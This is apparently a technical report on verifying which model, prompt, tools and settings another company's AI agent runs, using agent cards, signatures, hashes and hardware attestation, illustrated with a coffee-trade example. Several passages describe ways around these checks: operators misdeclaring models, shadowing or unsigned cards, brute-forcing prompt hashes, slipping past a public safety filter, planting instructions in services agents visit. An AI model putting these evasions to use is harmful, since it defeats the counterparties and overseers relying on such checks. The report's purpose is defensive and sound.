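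A matching hash is still useful because it shows that the prompt has not changed, which makes the café chain's record of ten good deliveries better evidence about this week's agent. In a dispute, a court could also hash the prompt the operator produces and compare the result with the declared hash, so the operator can't pass off a milder prompt as the one in use.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated organisations whose agents call one another. An agent's own organisation records the approved model, tool list and prompt hash in a token, and the receiving organisation compares that record with a report of what the agent is running now. These checks stopped the agent in every trial where its prompt had been edited or its model substituted. Without them, agents with a substituted model were never stopped, and agents with an edited prompt were stopped in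 27% of trials, when the model itself refused the new instructions.

Those perfect scores were nearly guaranteed, because the simulation compared the true configuration with the approved one inside a single program. Outside the simulation, the report comes from the calling agent's own machine, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the receiver can't detect a false report. The calling organisation also decides which prompt to approve, so if the wholesaler approved a dishonest prompt, its agent would pass every week.

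A prompt hash can also reveal more than the operator intended. Suppose the software firm uses a published template in which only the lowest price varies, and the café chain guesses that this price is between €5.00 and €9.99 a kilo. The chain can hash all 500 possible prompts and see which hash matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the prompt before hashing it. The operator has to reuse that string every week, because a new one would change the hash even if the prompt stayed the same.

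If a prompt contains a date or this week's prices, its hash changes whenever they do. The operator could hash only the fixed instructions, but it could then put anything in the rest of the prompt without changing the hash.

The remaining option is to declare a property of the prompt. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes property attestation, in which a trusted authority supplies the hashes of configurations that have a certain property, and the counterparty checks whether the reported hash is among them. An auditor could read the wholesaler's prompt, confirm that it forbids promising stock the warehouse does not hold, and publish its hash as that of a prompt with this property. The café chain would learn the one fact it needs without seeing the price floor. It would have to trust the auditor, and the model might still disobey the instruction.

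A declared property can also concern the software around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a named, publicly available safety filter ran on a reply, without revealing the agent's prompt. The proof is meaningful because anyone can inspect the filter's code and compute its expected hash. But one of the filters the researchers tried caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and a dishonest developer can study the public code to find ways past the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety. For any declared property, buyers should ask how often agents with that property still cause the harm they are worried about.

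### Tools

Tools determine what an agent can do, whatever its model and prompt. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the provider, model and model version and contains a hash of the agent's full tool list. If the agent gains, loses or updates a tool, the hash no longer matches, and the certificate stops working until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. Changes to the agent's memory don't affect the certificate. If the wholesaler's agent acquired a tool for charging customers' cards, the café chain would know before sending its next order that something had changed.

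Zhou hashes a tool's source code if it is public, and otherwise hashes only the tool's public description, which consists of its name, its version and the format of its inputs and outputs. A supplier could therefore rewrite a closed-source stock-checking tool without changing the hash, as long as the description stayed the same. The simulation by Nguyen and Husain has a similar weakness, because it identifies a tool by the name of its function and would not detect a change inside that function.

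A readable list of tools gives the buyer more information than a hash does, but it also helps competitors and attackers. Zhou notes that such a list can expose which proprietary tools a company uses, and offers signatures that prove selected facts about the certificate while hiding the rest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers who know which services an agent often visits could plant malicious instructions in them. The wholesaler could reasonably name the tools that affect its customers, such as invoicing and delivery booking, and hash the complete list.

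### Quantisation and sampling settings

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper and faster to run. It also changes the weights' values, so a quantised model is strictly a different version, although it often keeps the same name.

Whether a counterparty should care about quantisation depends on the model. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On telephone-company tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap grew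 to 16.7 percentage points. The Qwen-3.6 models showed no such damage, and 8-bit weights did almost no harm throughout. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found no significant loss of accuracy in quantised coding agents after statistical correction, but final accuracy is the kind of measure that hid the damage to Gemma.

There is a good case for including a field that gives the number of bits, since it would be short and reveal little. The weights hash is not a reliable substitute, because Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the saved model file, not the numbers in memory. An operator that keeps the 16-bit file and quantises the model as it loads would therefore report an unchanged hash.

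Neither draft has a field for sampling settings or reasoning effort, which can matter as much as the version. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026, none of the fields described so far would have changed. Operators may adjust these settings between requests, so a fixed value could soon be wrong. A minimum, such as a promise never to negotiate at less than high effort, would be easier to keep.

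### Five changes to the seller's agent

The table below lists five possible changes to the seller's agent against four declared fields. The entries apply to an honest operator that updates its declaration promptly and can hash the weights because it runs a downloadable model.

| Change | `agent_model` | Hash of the weights file | Hash of the system prompt | Hash of the tool list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
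| New snapshot | Changes, if it identifies the snapshot | Changes | Same | Same |
| Edited prompt | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Added tool | Same | Same | Same, unless the prompt describes the tool | Changes |
| Quantised weights | Usually the same | Changes if the operator saves a new file; same if it quantises on loading | Same | Same |
| Fallback to a smaller model | Same | Same | Same | Same |

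If the operator declared only `agent_model`, the café chain would reliably learn of at most one in five changes. Adding hashes of the prompt and tools would raise that to three. No field changes when the agent falls back to a smaller model. Even if the operator has listed that model in advance, the list stays the same when the agent switches to it.

For the coffee trade, a sensible declaration would list the snapshot and numerical precision (in bits) of every model that may answer, the minimum reasoning effort, and hashes of the fixed instructions and the tool list. But adding fields also causes more alarms. If the operator rewords its prompt every week, the café chain, which negotiates once a week, will see a different declaration every time. Unless somebody told it which changes matter, it would soon stop checking.

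## Publishing and signing the declaration

Once the wholesaler's operator has chosen the fields, it needs somewhere to publish them and a way to show that nobody has altered them since. One natural place is the agent card, a machine-readable file in which an agent describes itself to other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for passing tasks between different companies' agents, defines such a card. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and counts more than 150 supporting organisations. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still list 1.0.0 as the supported version on 2 November 2026, so a buyer is likely to encounter that version.

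### The A2A agent card

An agent that accepts requests over A2A must make a card available, usually at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its own domain. Buyers can also get cards from a directory. The card is written in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Before sending its first message, the café chain's agent reads the card to find out where to send orders and how to log in.

Version 1.0 requires eight fields:

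| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | What the agent is called and what it does |
| `version` | The version of the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Addresses and message formats for reaching the agent |
| `capabilities` | Which optional parts of the protocol the agent supports |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Types of content it accepts and returns |
| `skills` | Tasks it can perform, with descriptions and keywords |

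None of these is the model, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data format, lists no model field among the optional ones either. The optional `provider` field names the organisation that offers the agent, which this report calls the operator. That organisation may have no connection with the company that runs the model.

The `version` field is the easiest to misread. It holds a string such as `1.0.0`, and an early release of the A2A Protocol specification left its format to the organisation offering the agent. The wholesaler's operator could raise the number every time it changes the model or leave it at `1.0.0` for three years, and the card would be valid either way. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* advises raising the number when skill identifiers, addresses or capabilities change, so an operator could follow that advice and still replace the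 model without changing the number.

Also, only agents that receive requests need cards. The wholesaler's agent needs one, but the café chain's agent, which sends the requests, does not. A seller that wants to know which model the buyer's agent runs has to look elsewhere, for example in the credentials that agent uses to log in.

### Opaque execution

The missing model field fits opaque execution, one of A2A's guiding principles. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together using the abilities they advertise and the messages they exchange, without revealing their reasoning, plans or how their tools work. Ghumare counts the model among the things a caller does not get.

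IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* credits the principle with protecting private data and intellectual property. The principle also keeps the protocol simple, since two companies can connect agents built on different software without learning how each other's software works. The wholesaler can replace its model without asking buyers to change anything, but this also means the model can change without the café chain noticing.

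Under opaque execution, an operator does not have to share its agent's internal details, but the protocol allows it to share them, including the name of the model. Many readers of agent cards will not expect to find the model named there, and Storyteq, a software company, tells developers not to look for model selection in its agents' cards.

### Adding the model to the card

A2A allows extensions that add data the core protocol does not define. Each extension has a unique identifier, a description, a flag showing whether callers must support it, and a `params` object that can hold any fields its designer chooses. The wholesaler's operator could use an extension to publish the declaration sketched at the end of the previous section. The fragment below omits the other required fields and shortens the hashes.

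```json
{
  "name": "Bean Sales Agent",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "capabilities": {
    "extensions": [{
      "uri": "urn:example:model-declaration:v1",
      "description": "What this agent runs",
      "required": false,
      "params": {
        "models": ["claude-sonnet-4-6"],
        "minimumEffort": "high",
        "promptHash": "sha256:9f2c...",
        "toolListHash": "sha256:41ab...",
        "validUntil": "2026-12-14"
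      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The identifier here is invented. The extension is useful only to buyers who know what its fields mean, so a trade association could publish one definition for all coffee sellers. Setting `required` to `false` lets other buyers ignore the extension and order as before. If it were `true`, a buyer's agent that did not support the extension would get an error.

Adding a field called `model` at the top of the card is a mistake, even though it would be simpler. The specification advises software to ignore fields it does not recognise, so most buyers' agents would never read this one. The field could also break the signature, because an agent that drops it and then rebuilds the card to check the signature will get a different text from the one the operator signed.

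Some software keeps only part of the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with a name, description, interfaces, version and skills. That copy lacks the extension and the signature, so a buyer should fetch the original from the seller's domain.

Extensions can also attach data to individual messages, so the seller's agent could name a model in each offer. If the card lists two models, this would help the buyer tell which one wrote the offer. But the card's signature does not cover these messages, so the operator would have to sign them separately.

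Operators need not name the model publicly. A2A lets them keep a fuller card for callers who have logged in. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft since replaced by another, proposed a way to reveal only some of a card's fields.

### Signing and checking a card

Signatures are optional in A2A. They arrived with version 0.3 in July 2025, and version 1.0 fixed how to produce and check them. An operator that signs its card and a buyer that checks it go through five steps:

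1. **Put the card in canonical form.** The operator sets aside the `signatures` field and rewrites the rest in a standard layout, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces.
2. **Sign it.** The operator writes a short header that names the signing method and the key, and may include an address for the matching public key. It then signs the header and the card together with its private key, and adds the result to `signatures`.
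3. **Fetch the public key.** The buyer's agent gets it from the address in the header or from its own list of trusted keys.
4. **Verify.** The buyer's agent puts the card it received in canonical form and checks the signature against the result.
5. **Decide whether to trust the signer.** The buyer works out whose key it is and whether that organisation's statements are worth relying on.

The canonical form is needed because two programs can write the same data differently. Swapping the two fields in `{"version":"3.2.0","name":"Bean Sales Agent"}` leaves its content unchanged, but a signature over one version is not valid for the other. The Docs.rs documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, gives this reason, noting that common tools in Rust and Python order fields differently.

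Default values are more likely to cause trouble. Under the specification's detailed rules, `"streaming": false` stays in the canonical form if the operator set it explicitly, while an empty list of extensions is removed. The shorter list of verification steps includes removing properties with default values but omits this exception. If the operator follows the detailed rules and the buyer's developer follows the short list literally, the buyer's agent will drop `"streaming": false` and reject a genuine card.

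### One changed character, and one false name

As an example with small numbers, suppose the fingerprint of the canonical card is 7. The operator publishes the numbers 55 and 3 as its public key and keeps a third number, 27, secret. To sign, it raises 7 to the power of 27, divides the result by 55 and publishes the remainder, which is 28. To verify, the café chain cubes 28 to get 21,952 and divides that by 55. The remainder is 7, which matches the fingerprint the chain calculated from the card, so the signature is valid.

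Suppose an attacker changes one character of the card, from `claude-sonnet-4-6` to `claude-sonnet-4-5`. The fingerprint changes too, say to 12, but the cube of the signature still leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55, so the check fails. To pass, the attacker would need a signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 12. Anyone could find one by trial and error with a number as small as 55, but RS256, one of the signing methods in the specification's examples, applies the same principle to numbers more than 600 digits long, where trial and error is not feasible.

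Suppose instead that nobody interferes with the card, but the operator has moved the agent to a cheaper model. The operator leaves `claude-sonnet-4-6` in the card and signs the card. The café chain calculates a fingerprint, checks the signature, and gets a match. Steps 1 to 4 involve only the text of the card and a pair of keys, so they give the same result whichever model is running.

Ghumare rightly concludes that signing a card protects its integrity, but that the client still has to decide separately whether to hand work to the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards too broadly, as "cryptographic identity verification".

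Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which buyers send their orders. Verification fails if the attacker keeps the wholesaler's signature, but the attacker can instead sign the altered card with a new key and put that key's address in the header. A buyer's agent that fetches whatever key the header points to will then find the signature valid. The café chain should therefore compare the key with something it already knows, such as a key in its supply contract, or at least require that the key come from the wholesaler's own domain.

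A valid signature also has no date unless the operator adds one. The header A2A requires identifies the method and the key, but not the time of signing. A card signed last year therefore still passes verification, as long as the operator has not withdrawn the key. The `validUntil` field in the sample card limits this if buyers' agents read it.

A card can have several signatures, mainly so that operators can replace old keys. In principle, an auditor could add one to support the model name. But each signature covers the entire card, and the format has no way to limit what a signer vouches for, so the auditor would also be vouching for the description of the agent's skills. The specification advises clients to verify at least one signature but does not require any particular signer's, so a buyer's agent that stopped at the operator's valid signature would not notice that the auditor's was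 missing. An auditor that wants to vouch only for the model would do better to sign a separate statement that the card links to.

### Other places to declare the model

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) goes further than A2A in describing the model. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which one server confirms to other services who is logging in. It adds a required `agent_model` field and a recommended `agent_version` field. `agent_version` is the version of the model, whereas `version` in an A2A card is the version of the agent, so software that copies one into the other will produce a false declaration. The required field is also easy to fill in with a vague value. The proposal's own examples, `gpt-4` and `claude-3-opus`, do not identify a dated snapshot.

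OIDC-A also describes an attestation endpoint, where a service can ask about a particular agent by sending its identifier and a fresh random number. The endpoint returns a signed reply with the model details, the version and the time. Including the time is an improvement on a signed card. The random number is meant to prevent someone from replaying an old reply, but this works only if the signature covers the number, and the proposal does not list it among the reply's contents.

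An attestation from this endpoint does not necessarily verify which model an agent runs. The proposal recommends that agents supply technical evidence, such as a report from secure hardware, but does not require it. Without such evidence, the server can only repeat what the operator has told it, and the café chain would have a recent signed declaration from another party that has not inspected the model.

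The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a directory that puts a version number in each agent's name, so two releases of the wholesaler's agent would have different names. It also keeps a transparency log, a public record that the directory can add entries to but can't quietly remove them from. If the wholesaler registered release 3.3.0 on a Wednesday, the café chain could confirm that on the following Monday. But the version number again identifies the agent's release, not its model, so if an operator changed the model without registering a new release, the log would have no entry for the change.

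ERC-8004 is a specification for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent's owner records a link to a file that describes the agent, and other people can post feedback or the results of checks. A proposal would extend it for AI system transparency. The blockchain can show which account made an entry and when, but the account's owner writes the description. A model name disclosed this way is therefore no better supported than one in a signed card, unless an independent checker has examined the agent and posted a result.

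The OAuth profile by McGuinness, whose optional model field the previous section described, puts the declaration in an access token. The agent that sends the request presents the token, so the profile fills the gap that A2A leaves on the buyer's side.

| Carrier | Information about the model | Who vouches for it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card | None, unless an extension adds it | The operator, if it signs | Version 1.0 since March 2026 |
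| OIDC-A | Name required, version recommended | The server that issues the identity | One author's proposal |
| OAuth profile | Name and version, both optional | An attester, through the server that issues the token | Individual draft, expiring 5 January 2027 |
| ANS | Version of the agent, in its name | The operator that registers it; the log preserves the entry | A directory service, separate from A2A |
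| ERC-8004 extension | Whatever the agent's owner discloses | The owner, or a checker that posts a result | Proposed |

An A2A extension is the practical choice for the wholesaler today because its buyers' software already reads the agent card. The other options matter more for showing who vouches for the statement.

### Three tiers of assurance

In McGuinness's draft, the "attester" is whoever confirms an agent's details to the server that issues its access token. The draft distinguishes three tiers by who the attester is and what it relies on. The roles in the coffee trade are reversed here, since the café chain's agent logs in to place an order and the wholesaler wants to know what it is dealing with.

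In *platform self-attestation*, the attester is the control software of the platform that runs the agent. It looks up and reports which model it configured for the session, so the wholesaler relies on the platform's own records. McGuinness sees some protection in the separation between the control software and the running agents, because a hijacked agent can't simply rewrite its own entry. The separation doesn't prevent a platform from deliberately misreporting its models.

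In *hardware-rooted attestation*, the attester also uses evidence from a secure enclave or similar hardware. The draft applies this assurance to claims about the environment in which the agent runs. Even with a genuine enclave, the model name can still be wrong if it came from a settings file and the hardware never measured the weights. By default, the server that issues the token also does not pass on the hardware evidence, so the wholesaler would have to trust that the server examined it properly.

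In *independent attestation*, the attester is a different party from the platform's operator. The attester can be an outside auditor, but the draft's example is a business that attests the agents it runs on somebody else's platform. If the café chain rented space on a platform and vouched for its own agent, that would count as independent attestation, even though the wholesaler would be taking the word of the party it is bargaining with. A counterparty should therefore check whether the attester is independent of the people who would gain from a false answer, because the tier's name doesn't guarantee it.

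The tiers also overlap and are not strictly ordered by strength. An attester can be both independent and hardware-based, and an independent auditor who reads a settings file once a year may provide weaker evidence about this Monday than a platform that checks its records at every login. Under the draft, organisations should document which tier they provide and must not present self-attestation as either of the others. The profile defines no agent field for the tier, so the wholesaler would have to find that documentation and trust it.

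### Stale cards, unsigned cards and unchecked signatures

Developers often type the card by hand. In the Ghumare guide's example code, the card is a block of text in the source file, with `version='1.0.0'` written into it, while a separate component does the agent's work. If the software firm that operates the wholesaler's agent followed this pattern, changing the model in that component would accidentally leave the old name on the card. It is safer to generate the declaration from the settings the agent loads when it starts, and to sign it in the same automated step.

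Hand-written cards become outdated even where one would expect the most care. The sample card in the A2A Protocol specification still has a field called `security`, which is named `securityRequirements` in the current format. Because software should ignore unknown fields, a program reading that sample could overlook the login requirement. Atlassian's *Agent Card schema* still places the card for its Rovo agent at `/.well-known/agent.json`, an address that A2A replaced in July 2025.

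A correct new card may also fail to reach the buyer. To save traffic, buyers' agents keep a copy of the card and check with the server whether it has changed. The server can compare a short tag, which the specification allows it to derive from the card's `version` field. If the operator updates the model name but leaves `version` at `3.2.0`, the tag stays the same, the server reports no change, and the café chain keeps the old declaration. The operator can avoid this by deriving the tag from a hash of the whole card, which the specification also allows.

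If the café chain fetches an unsigned card directly from the wholesaler's domain, the encrypted connection still protects it on the way. A signature is more useful when the card comes through a directory or another company's platform, or when the café chain needs to prove months later what the operator had declared. A saved copy of an unsigned card is poor evidence, because the café chain could have edited it.

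A signature protects only those who check it. AG2's *Card Signing* documentation, which covers a software framework for building agents, describes signing and checking as separate options that developers must each switch on. The wholesaler can therefore sign every card while the café chain's agent accepts them all without checking the signatures. Ghumare recommends that developers who do only one security task this quarter add the check on the client's side.

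If a buyer's agent verifies signatures when they are present but also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can get past the check by deleting the `signatures` field. The card remains valid because the field is optional. The café chain's agent should record that the wholesaler signed last Monday's card and refuse an unsigned one this Monday.

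## Attesting the running model with secure hardware

An operator writes and signs its own agent card, so the signature stays valid whichever model is running. With remote attestation, the statement comes from the machine's processor instead, and others can check it remotely. The exchange below assumes the simplest case, in which the wholesaler's operator runs a downloadable model itself on a machine with a secure enclave.

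### Who does what in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary. The attester is the machine whose software is in question. It produces evidence, a signed set of claims about its own state. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are the hashes it should expect to find and usually come from the software's publisher. The chip's manufacturer supplies endorsements, vouching that its chips measure software correctly and protect their signing keys. The verifier passes its conclusion to the relying party, which decides how to act on it.

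| Role | In the coffee trade |
|---|---|
| Attester | The machine running the seller's agent |
| Endorser | The manufacturer of that machine's processor |
| Reference value provider | The publisher of the model, and the software firm for its own program and prompt |
| Verifier | The café chain's own software, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | The café chain's agent, which decides whether to order |

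One organisation may hold several of these roles, so the café chain should find out who holds each one. If the software firm behind the seller's agent also ran the verifier, the café chain would again have to trust the firm about which model the agent runs.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the seller's machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows it to any buyer who asks. In the background-check model, the buyer receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier of its own choosing. The passport model is less work for a small buyer, and the seller can show the same result to hundreds of buyers. However, each buyer must decide whether to trust a verifier that the seller picked.

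Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both routes in its encrypted hosting service, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*. On machines with AMD processors, software on the customer's side checks the evidence. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks it and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes.

### One exchange before an order

Measurement begins when the seller's machine starts. Code fixed in the hardware hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the one after, and so on up to the program that serves the model. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the last step for a language model, in which an open-source serving program hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the evidence. Buyers can believe that hash because they can read the program that computed it. The same program could also hash the system prompt.

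On Monday morning, the two sides then go through six steps:

1. The buyer's agent sends a fresh random number. The report must contain it, so the operator can't replay a report it saved before Wednesday night.
2. The enclave puts the hashes of the serving program, the weights and the system prompt into a report. The hashes come from the files the machine loaded, so an outdated line in a settings file can't put last month's version in the report.
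3. The enclave adds the buyer's random number and a public encryption key. It generated the matching private key itself and never releases it.
4. The chip signs the report with a key that the operator's software cannot read, which stops the operator from writing a report of its own.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, which exposes software that imitates a chip. It rejects an enclave in debugging mode, because the machine's owner could then interfere with it. It also compares the hashes with the reference values, which exposes a genuine enclave running the wrong model.
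6. The buyer's agent encrypts its first offer with the public key from the report. Without this step, the operator could let an honest enclave answer the verifier while another machine ran a cheaper model and did the negotiating.

With invented values, the reports from two Mondays might contain:

| Part of the report | 5 October | 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program | `a3f1...` | `a3f1...` |
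| Weights | `7c1e...` | `b04d...` |
| System prompt | `52d8...` | `52d8...` |
| Buyer's random number | `4417` | `9302` |

Before making its first offer, the café chain learns that the weights have changed but the instructions haven't. If `b04d...` is on the publisher's list, the chain also learns which version it is dealing with.

The random number shows only that the chip signed the report after the buyer requested it. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the values in the report may date from when the machine started. If the serving program could load new weights without hashing them, the report would still contain the old hash, so somebody has to read the program and rule that out. Restarting the program with another model would not help a dishonest operator during a negotiation, because the new enclave would generate a new key and could not read messages that the buyer had encrypted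 with the old one.

By reading the program, a reviewer can also find behaviour that the declared fields don't cover. A seller's agent can fall back to a smaller model without changing any field in its declaration, but a reviewer can find the fallback code if it is in the measured program. The same is true of code that quantises the weights on loading or lowers the reasoning effort at busy times. The operator would have to include its settings files in the measurement too, because otherwise it could switch these functions on without changing any hash.

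### When the model runs on a GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, which an enclave in the main processor does not automatically protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six enclave platforms and finds that those in ordinary processors can use a GPU but cannot protect data in the GPU's own memory. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 extends protection to that memory and to the GPU's computation. Without such a mode, the processor could report the right hash and then pass the weights to a GPU whose memory the operator can alter.

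The customer therefore needs evidence about both chips, and so depends on two manufacturers instead of one. On AMD machines in Cohere's service, the customer's software checks the processor's report against AMD's certificates. It then uses an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's reference values. The evidence must also show that the GPU started with debugging off and confidential mode on.

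A customer who wants to confirm the model version should also ask what the hashes cover. Cohere lists the firmware, the operating system kernel, the "inference workload", the rules for what may run in the enclave, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The list does not mention the model's weights, so the customer needs to know whether the workload's hash includes them.

Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation of this kind ties a provider to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. One alternative is to leave the GPU untrusted and check its work. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation and an enclave in the main processor verifies each result before using it. The system does not try to keep the model or the messages secret, but a buyer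 who only wants to know which model answered doesn't need secrecy. The two chips have to exchange a lot of data, which limits the system's speed.

### A receipt for each answer

The café chain learns from the Monday exchange what the seller's machine had loaded. But the exchange leaves no record tying a particular offer to a particular model. The chain might want such a record if the two sides later argued over which version had offered 40 sacks by Friday.

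*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes such a record. AIR is an individual internet draft that expires on 6 January 2027. After each request to the model, a program in an enclave signs a file that is typically smaller than a kilobyte. The file contains the time, the enclave's measurements, and hashes of the model, the request, the response and the hardware report. AIR complements the EAT profile by Messous and colleagues, which describes an agent in general and does not record individual answers.

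The receipt is evidence about the enclave only if the signing key belongs to that enclave, so the program generates the key inside the enclave and ties it to the hardware report. Intel's reports have only 64 bytes for such data, so the draft has the program hash the key together with a random number and several other values and put the 64-byte result there. A buyer who doesn't check this link has only an ordinary signed log entry, which the draft forbids anyone to present as proof of secure hardware.

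Even with a valid key, some fields rest on the program's word alone. The draft sorts them by what a buyer can check:

| Field | What the café chain can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Nothing; the operator chooses the text |
| Hash of the model | Compare it with a published hash |
| Hash of the response | Hash the reply it received and compare |
| Enclave measurements | Compare them with the hardware report |
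| Time of the answer | Nothing; it comes from the program's own clock |

A buyer should therefore ignore the readable version number and use the hash. Like the hash in the EAT profile, this hash does not show whether the model was quantised when it was loaded.

AIR has further limits for an agent. To prepare one offer, the wholesaler's agent may call the model once to request a stock check, again to write the message and a third time to review the price. Each call produces its own receipt, and the AIR draft doesn't yet define a way to link them. The café chain also can't recompute the hash of a request that includes the wholesaler's private instructions, because it has never seen them. Tsyrulnikov suggests separate hashes for the system prompt and the tool results as a possible later addition.

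Receipts also prove less in a later dispute than they seem to. The hardware report behind them usually dates from when the program started, so a valid receipt doesn't show when the model produced the answer. A random number from the buyer can show the buyer that a receipt is recent, but not an auditor who didn't see when the number was sent. An operator could also withhold some receipts without the auditor being able to tell. The draft leaves these problems to an outside log that records when each receipt arrived and a rule that operators must submit every receipt. The draft also covers only the main processor, so evidence about the GPU has to come separately.

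### Two systems built for agents

The proof-of-guardrail system of Jin and colleagues applies attestation to a working agent. The hardware first hashes a public wrapper program that contains a safety filter. The developer's agent then enters the enclave as secret input, so its prompt stays private and does not affect the hash. Every message to or from the agent passes through the wrapper. When the agent replies, the wrapper obtains a hardware report that includes hashes of the user's message and the reply. The user can then confirm that this filter ran on this reply. But if the developer sets the model's name in the secret input, the developer can switch models without changing the proof.

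The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in an Amazon enclave. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the check caught every change. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave slowed the rest of the work more, mainly because of encryption and the indirect route that network traffic has to take. The paper reports an average slowdown of 34%, but its four measurements range from 25% to 38% and have a mean of 30%.

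The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, or roughly $140 a month. That was 18.5 times the price of a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave, which cost about 1 cent an hour, or roughly $8 a month. A wholesaler could easily afford the more expensive machine if attestation brought in a few orders.

Jin and colleagues warn that a valid proof does not show that an agent is safe. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent finds a way past the filter, and the agent keeps giving false advice with valid proofs attached. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also get around the wrapper, so they suggest that developers load only prompts into it, not executable code.

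Agent Trust Infrastructure, which Nguyen and Husain tested in simulation, checks more of the agent by comparing its model, tools and prompt hash with approved values. When they replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the new model did the job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap, which shows why such a check is useful. The system's checks, including those of signatures and permissions, took about 174 microseconds per request in total.

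The system was this fast partly because it used no secure hardware. One program ran both the agents and the checks, and it made the comparison only when a request first entered the group of organisations. If the wholesaler's agent passed an order to a haulier's agent, nothing would check the haulier's model. In the simulated attacks, each organisation checked its own agents. Nguyen and Husain have released separate software that lets a receiver check a caller from another organisation, but their attack results do not cover it. That software depends on a report from the caller's own machine, and they name secure hardware as a way to strengthen it.

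### When the model runs on somebody else's server

Jin and colleagues ran their agent in an enclave, but the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an external service. The enclave sent each request to that service and received text back. Most operators trying to attest an agent today would be in the same position, because they do not have the weights of the models they use.

In this arrangement, attestation covers only the caller. The hardware report can show that a particular program sent the buyer's message to OpenAI's genuine address and requested a particular model, but not which weights answered. If the software firm had written `chat-latest` into the measured program, the enclave would correctly prove that the agent requested `chat-latest` on both Mondays, even though the alias had switched to a different model version in between.

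So the provider has to vouch for the model. The strongest way is to run the model in the provider's own enclaves and let customers check them. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft does this on Azure and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, according to the same paper. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response. If an operator's agent also ran in an enclave, the operator could check the provider's evidence there and pass on the result. The café chain would then receive one chain of evidence from the weights to the offer.

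A provider that doesn't use enclaves could sign a statement with each response naming the version that wrote it. Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. This objection is weaker for the café chain than for the provider's own customer. A model provider gains nothing from a higher price for coffee beans, so its signature is better evidence than the wholesaler's. The provider could still save money by answering with a cheaper model, and the signature would not reveal that.

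Even when the model's server is in an enclave, other parts of the agent usually are not. Forough and colleagues classify external tools, storage and online services as outside the protected area or only partly inside it, and conclude that no established framework yet covers a whole agent. The café chain could have perfect evidence of the model version and still receive a false promise because the wholesaler's stock database was wrong.

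### What the verifier compares the hash with

The six-step exchange works only if the verifier knows which hashes to expect. For software, the best source is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file, so anyone can build the program, hash it and compare. A buyer can't repeat the training that produced a model's weights, so the verifier must either hash the published weights file or trust the hash the publisher provides.

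| What the seller runs | How the café chain gets the expected hash | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source program with a reproducible build | Builds the program itself | That reviewers understood the source code |
| Downloadable weights | Hashes the published file | The publisher's account of what the model is |
| Closed program or closed weights | Takes the hash from the company | Everything except that the hash matches |

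In the last case, as Imamura puts it, the verifier can confirm only that something with this hash is running. Cohere tries to stay in the first row by publishing its source code and building it reproducibly. It also publishes the approved measurements in signed releases, and a public log records their signatures. A customer can rebuild the software and compare its measurements with the published ones, or pay somebody else to do so.

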